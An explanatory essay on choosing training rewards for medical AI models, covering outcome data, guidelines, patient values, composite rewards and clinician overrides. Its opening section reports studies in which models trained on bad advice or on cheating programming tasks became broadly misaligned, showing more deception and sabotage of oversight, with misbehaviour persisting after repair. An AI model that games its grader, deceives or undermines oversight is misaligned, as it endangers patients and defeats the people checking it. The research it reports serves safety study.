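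Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including immoral ones, from its first training text. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the patterns associated with immoral characters, because those patterns make bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on the characters' other behaviour too. They found internal activity that fits this explanation. Increasing it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the affected models.

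If the explanation is right, an honest mistake in a medical reward should be much less dangerous. A model that learned from the old stroke guidelines to recommend compression stockings would be making the same mistake as thousands of careful physicians, and nothing about the advice suggests malice. Context does seem to matter, since *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, reports that the insecure code had no such effect when the training data gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on security. The amount of bad advice probably matters too, and an error shared with physicians affects only some of a model's answers.

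But we can't set a safe limit just by counting the wrong answers in the training data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained models on bad advice about cars, careers and education. After training on the career advice, 45% of one model's test answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on only a random 5% of the examples produced roughly the full effect.

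Exploiting a flawed grader may be a closer parallel to these experiments than following a mistaken guideline. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks and found no broad misbehaviour of the original kind, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight. It is not known whether a medical model that learns to fool its grader would change in the same way, but the risk is another reason to fix grading errors before training.

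The damage is often easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on a few hundred good examples nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. Correct health advice worked even on a model that had learned to misbehave from insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after such repairs a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original bad training data. A model trained on bad medical advice could therefore still misbehave when asked about someone's health, so a developer who repairs one should repeat the tests with medical details added to the questions.

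## When should expert preference give way to guidelines or outcomes?

Physicians can make the same errors as one another, guidelines can be based on opinion, and recorded outcomes can make a helpful drug look deadly. No training signal is right for all of medicine, so a developer has to choose one for each task, and sometimes for each part of a task.

### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to split the task into facts, values and communication, because the developer needs separate evidence on each.

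For the factual part, the developer should ask five questions about the outcome that the advice is supposed to improve:

1. Do the records show it for nearly every patient, including those whom physicians chose not to test or treat?
2. Does it happen soon enough to train on before medical practice changes?
3. Is it common enough to separate good advice from bad with the number of patients available?
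4. Does it matter to patients in itself?
5. Can the developer tell how much the decision contributed to it, either because someone assigned treatment at random or because the records contain what physicians based their choices on?

If every answer is yes, the developer should train on outcomes. If any answer is no, the developer should check whether a guideline has a recommendation that covers this patient and is based on randomised trials. If so, the developer should train the model to follow that recommendation. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on expert judgement and should train the model to report how uncertain that judgement is.

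When the answer to any of the first three questions is no, more money and time can often change it to yes, as the thorough follow-up in Penda's trial showed. More data of the same kind doesn't help with the last two. A larger collection of heart recordings, for example, would not have revealed that the drugs in CAST were killing people. The fifth question matters less when a model only makes predictions, as long as nobody uses a prediction to withhold the treatment that made it come true. That was the danger for the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

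Putting guidelines second doesn't rank them below hospital records, because randomised trials also produce outcome data, usually the best kind, and a guideline is often the most practical way for a model to learn from them. If a model trained on records contradicts a good trial of the same treatment in similar patients, the developer should believe the trial. A recommendation that rests only on a committee's opinion should count as expert judgement, however strongly worded.

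Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that uncertainty should also determine whether a system makes a recommendation, collects more information or hands the decision to a person. A system that sometimes declines to answer may be more useful than one that always answers. How cautious it should be depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. Recommending a knee replacement, for example, calls for more caution than sending a reminder, which a clinic can stop if it doesn't help.

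### How many strokes is a bleed worth?

Even perfect outcome data would not settle the anticoagulant decision. These drugs cut the risk of stroke by at least 64%, according to Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*. Suppose that, among 100 patients at fairly high risk, the drug reduces the number of strokes in a year from 4 to 1.4 and raises the number of major bleeds from 1 to 2.5. If one major bleed is as bad as *w* strokes, the total harm is

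without the drug: 4 + 1 × w

with the drug: 1.4 + 2.5 × w

The drug prevents 2.6 strokes and causes 1.5 bleeds, so treatment is better unless someone considers a bleed more than about 1.73 times as bad as a stroke (*w* > 2.6 ÷ 1.5).

The 70-year-old woman has less to gain, because her yearly risk of stroke is only between 1% and 2%. At 1.5%, the same drug would prevent about one stroke a year among 100 women like her. If it still caused 1.5 extra bleeds, treatment would be better only if *w* were below 0.65. The table gives the total harm per 100 patients, counted in strokes:

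| Value of *w* | Higher-risk patients, no drug | Higher-risk patients, drug | Women like the 70-year-old, no drug | Women like the 70-year-old, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 4.4 | **2.4** | 1.9 | **1.5** |
| 1 | 5.0 | **3.9** | **2.5** | 3.0 |
| 2 | **6.0** | 6.4 | **3.5** | 5.5 |

These figures are illustrative, and better data could change them. If a newer drug caused one extra bleed instead of 1.5, the 70-year-old woman's threshold would rise from 0.65 to 0.98. The choice of *w* determines whether the drug is the better option for her, but it hardly matters for the higher-risk patients, for whom the drug is better at any plausible value.

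### Whose values?

Physicians and patients may use different values of *w*. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 Canadian physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. They varied the risks until each person changed their mind about treatment. On average, patients would accept up to 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years on warfarin, and physicians up to 10.3. Patients wanted it to prevent at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people in that time, and physicians at least 2.5. In the example above, the drug would prevent about two strokes per 100 women like the 70-year-old over two years, which is enough for the average patient but not for the average physician.

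*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* supports the same conclusion. The patients' answers give a *w* of about 0.38, while the physicians' give a *w* of 1, because they considered a disabling stroke and a major bleed outside the skull equally important. With these values, patients would choose the drug for the 70-year-old woman and physicians would not, wherever in the 1% to 2% range her risk lies. This comparison is rough, because some strokes aren't disabling and some bleeds occur inside the skull. Still, a reward model trained on these physicians' choices could, without making any factual errors, learn to advise against a drug that most patients in her position would want.

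Other studies found no such gap. In 2015, Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues asked 96 patients and 96 physicians how many extra bleeds they would accept to prevent three strokes (*Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*). The median answer in both groups was ten, so *w* was 0.3 for the typical patient and the typical physician. When Kılıckesmez and colleagues had 230 Turkish patients and 194 cardiologists rank ten features of anticoagulants, both groups gave preventing strokes about three times as much weight as avoiding major bleeds. However, that survey measured how important each feature seemed in general, not how many bleeds people would accept to prevent a stroke. Some of the researchers behind the Turkish survey and the Japanese experiment worked for drug companies that sell anticoagulants.

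It is therefore unclear whether physicians as a group worry too much about bleeding, but the differences between individual patients are better established. The patients whom Alonso-Coello and colleagues interviewed would accept anywhere from 0 to 100 extra bleeds, compared with 0 to 50 for physicians. One cluster of patients would accept fewer than ten and another more than 35, and no physicians belonged to the second cluster. If the 70-year-old woman would accept at most four extra bleeds to prevent three strokes, her *w* is at least 0.75 and she should decline the drug. If she would accept up to five, her *w* is 0.6 and she should take it.

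Replacing a panel of physicians with a panel of patients would thus solve only part of the problem, because a model trained on the average patient would still give many people the wrong advice. It would be better for the model to learn to find out what each patient cares about and use the answer. A developer could invent patients with different risks and values of *w*, reward the model for asking about both, and have a program check whether the final advice fits each patient. That would be a verifiable reward for respecting a patient's values, although real patients are much less clear about their values than invented ones.

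Patient surveys are a reasonable fallback when the model can't ask the patient what they value. They are a poor source of facts, because people don't learn how well a drug prevents strokes by living with atrial fibrillation. One patient's values also aren't enough when a decision affects other people. Someone with a cold may be happy to take an antibiotic just in case, but this encourages resistant bacteria that can infect others.

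### The procedure on other tasks

The table applies the five questions to anticoagulants and four other tasks:

| Task | Recorded for nearly everyone? | Soon? | Common? | Matters to patients? | Can the developer credit it to the decision? | Main training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose in hospital | Yes | Within hours | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by randomising | Outcomes |
| Reading a knee X-ray | Yes, if someone asks about pain | At once | Yes | Yes | Not needed for a prediction | Outcomes |
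| Anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation | In trials | Over years | No | Yes | In trials | Trial-based guideline, then the patient's values |
| Fluid dose in sepsis | Yes | Within 90 days | Yes | Yes | Not from ordinary records | Guideline where trials exist, otherwise expert judgement |
| Tone of a message | Rarely | Varies | Varies | Partly | Yes, by randomising | Readers' preferences |

Insulin dosing is the best case for training on outcomes, because hospital staff measure blood glucose many times a day and a wrong dose shows up within hours. Glucose is a surrogate endpoint, but very low glucose is dangerous in itself, so it is much closer to what patients care about than extra heartbeats were in CAST. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a system that learned insulin doses from the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated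 reward was 1.29 points higher than clinicians' in the internal test but only 0.39 points higher in outside data, so even a system for a well-suited task needs testing elsewhere.

Insulin dosing can also be tested quickly. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a trial in which Ying and colleagues compared a machine-learning system with senior endocrinologists in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the system wasn't meaningfully worse. A trial that measured strokes instead would have needed far longer.

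Under the procedure, a model that reads knee X-rays should be trained to match patients' reported pain rather than radiologists' grades. A model trained this way in one study explained more of the pain gap between Black patients and others than the grades did. If the model is meant to advise on whether to replace the knee, the developer instead needs trials of surgery or a guideline based on them. The patient then has to decide whether the likely relief is worth the risk and the months of recovery.

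For sepsis, the answers to the first four questions support training on outcomes, since deaths are common, quick and well recorded. The fifth question rules it out because of confounding. Zhao adds that the record may show what a physician ordered rather than what the patient received. The developer should therefore turn to guidelines. But ARISE FLUIDS found no clear difference in deaths between giving more fluid and giving less, so trials leave a wide range of reasonable doses. Within that range, a model should present its suggestion as a judgement and list what would change it. Systems like the AI Clinician can still help find strategies to test in trials.

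The tone of a message is mostly a matter of preference. Its readers should be the main judges, because a physician knows too much to notice when an explanation is confusing. The facts still have to be checked, by physicians or against guidelines, because a model could otherwise learn to write messages that readers like but that are wrong.

This is also one of the easiest areas in which to run experiments. Zhao describes *micro-randomised trials*, in which an app repeatedly chooses at random whether to send a person a prompt, or which prompt to send. These trials can show whether a gentler reminder gets more people to take their tablets. But they usually measure behaviour over a short time, and people may stop noticing messages they see every day. Taking more tablets also benefits patients only if the tablets help them.

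### Guidelines as limits

A developer can combine these signals, for example by training the model to improve patient outcomes while forbidding certain actions, such as giving a drug to someone who is allergic to it.

Zhao warns that a model trained with a penalty for a forbidden action can still take that action if it expects to gain more points than it loses. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and the penalty for giving a drug despite an allergy is 5. If the model wrongly estimates that the drug raises the chance of survival from 80% to 86%, it expects to gain 6 points and lose 5, so it gives the drug. A larger error could outweigh a larger penalty in the same way. Removing the drug from the list of available actions works whatever the model estimates. Some methods instead limit the average rate of violations, which may not be enough when a single one can kill.

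In *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, Qin, Yu and Wang (2025) built a system along these lines. It starts with a policy that stays close to the treatments in past records. Its reward is the estimated effect of a treatment compared with a cautious alternative. A safety check screens each action, and the system consults an expert only when it is very uncertain. It did better than standard methods and rarely needed the expert, but Qin and colleagues tested it only on simulated patients. Confounding will make the estimated effects much less reliable in a real hospital.

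It seems safer to use guidelines mainly to rule out well-established harms and leave the model some freedom to choose among the remaining treatments. A system required to give every recommended treatment would have kept putting compression stockings on stroke patients until the guideline changed.

Keeping the rules separate from what the model has learned also makes them easier to update. When Cui and colleagues replaced one set of liver transplant criteria with another in their liver cancer model's instructions, its recommendation changed accordingly without retraining. They showed this for only one patient, so it isn't clear how reliably it works.

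### Adding rewards together

Developers more often give each signal a weight and add them up, which produces a *composite reward*. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tested one using 8,201 patient records from a Chinese hospital. They first trained a model to imitate the records, then trained a copy further with the reward

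0.3 × treatment type + 0.3 × ovarian stimulation protocol + 0.2 × starting dose + 0.2 × type of infertility

Each part depended on whether the model's answer matched what the patient's physicians had recorded. A dose within 25 units of theirs earned full credit, and one within 50 units earned half.

| | Imitation only | Imitation, then composite reward |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment type, accuracy | 73.8% | 76.5% |
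| Stimulation protocol, accuracy | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Starting dose, average error | 43.9 units | 44.9 units |

Only one of the four rewarded parts improved. The protocol got slightly worse despite having one of the highest weights, so putting a high weight on what a developer wants doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

Physicians then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each plan came from. They chose the imitation model's plan as best 51.2% of the time, the composite-reward model's 26.2% and the original physicians' 22.7%. They found the imitation model's reasoning clearer and its plans more practical, although the differences in ratings were small. The composite reward didn't score explanations, which may be why they didn't improve.

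Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. It is less puzzling given that the reward measured agreement with one group of physicians, while the review measured approval by another. Neither measured whether patients had a baby. Clinics usually know within weeks whether a treatment led to a pregnancy, so infertility care looks like a promising place to train on outcomes, if developers can deal with confounding.

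Cui and colleagues calculate the liver cancer model's reward by adding five scores. A response can earn up to one point for correctly extracting nine facts about the patient, one for using the required format, one for being brief, one for ranking treatments as the guideline does, and two for estimating survival accurately. It can therefore earn three of the six points without a suitable treatment or a good estimate of survival. This may do less harm than it seems to, because GRPO compares answers to the same question, so points that every answer earns cancel out. Multiplying the scores instead, as Bhatt and Zitnik did for GUIDER, can be safer.

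The evidence for the liver cancer model comes from old records and from 60 selected cases. When junior physicians used the model, their first choice of treatment matched a specialist panel's 73.0% of the time, up from 63.3% without it. Among more experienced physicians, agreement with the panel fell from 66.7% to 63.2%. Nobody has yet tested whether using the model improves patient outcomes.

The weights in a composite reward are value judgements, even when a developer chooses them by trial and error. Having a language model write the reward, as Xu and colleagues did with components for survival, confidence and competence, doesn't remove the judgement. Zhao wants researchers to vary the weights as a main part of every study. If a small change leads to very different advice, Zhao thinks the reward has a problem and the researchers can't claim to have found the best policy. This happens with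 the 70-year-old woman, whose advice reverses when *w* rises from 0.6 to 0.7. When people reasonably disagree about a weight, Zhao recommends reporting the outcomes separately instead of as a single total, which in her case means telling her the numbers of strokes and bleeds.

### Learning from overrides

Once a system is in use, clinicians accept, change or reject its advice every day. In studies of medication alerts, they overrode between 46% and 96% of them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each override as a preference and later checking how the patient fared. Unlike a panel's quick verdict, an override comes from someone responsible for a real patient.

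Their main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of going into hospital with heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. That could happen for several reasons, and the system should learn something different from each:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should update |
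|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient admits to not taking a medicine | The facts it collects |
| The clinician has the same facts and disagrees | An experienced physician thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
| There isn't enough time or staff | The clinician plans to discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| A local rule forbids it | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its description of the clinic |
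| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians rarely give their reasons, so the system has to infer them from patterns, such as whether someone always rejects the same kind of advice.

The last row leads to what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer such patients because they don't feel able to start the drug themselves, while the 15 who know how to use it accept the advice. A reward model that counts everyone equally will score referral higher, and the system will stop recommending a drug that works, when the 35 clinicians actually needed help carrying out the advice. Ordinary panels could produce the same error if physicians mark down treatments they wouldn't feel comfortable giving.

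To prevent this, Singh and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula so that skilled clinicians count for more:

P(clinician prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

β = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Skill ranges from 0 to 1 and can differ by area of medicine. In the example, each of the 15 skilled clinicians has to count more than 2.3 times as much as each of the other 35 to change the result.

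It is hard to work out which clinicians are skilled. The system estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the current reward model predicts their choices. If that model has already learned from the majority that referral is better, the 35 will look more skilled than the 15, and each further round of training will make the mistake worse. Singh and colleagues recognise that the calculation could settle on a bias that clinicians share. They suggest starting with credentials and experience as a rough guide to skill. They would then check the finished reward model against outcomes for patients whose data was not used in training, and start again if the choices it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes.

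Outcomes thus serve as a veto on expert preference and not as part of the reward. This is a sensible use of data that may be too sparse to train on, but the veto's reliability depends on the comparison behind it. Clinicians may refer their sickest patients to a cardiologist, which would make referral look harmful even if it helped. Singh and colleagues accept that the check needs proper methods for dealing with confounding, but they don't develop them.

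Some errors would also be hard to detect. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so no new evidence appears and the low override rate looks like success. The system would have to bring back some abandoned recommendations from time to time and compare its advice with guidelines. High acceptance rates can also mislead, because a clinician who accepts 95% of the advice without thinking looks like an expert who agrees with it. Giving skilled clinicians more weight will also reinforce any mistakes they share.

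Payment also affects the signal. Where clinics are paid for each visit, a referral may earn money whether or not it helps the patient, so Singh and colleagues include the type of payment contract in their reward model. They think the method works best where insurers pay for results, such as controlling a patient's blood pressure. They developed the proposal from their work on one live system and have not yet published results showing that it improves either the advice or patients' health.
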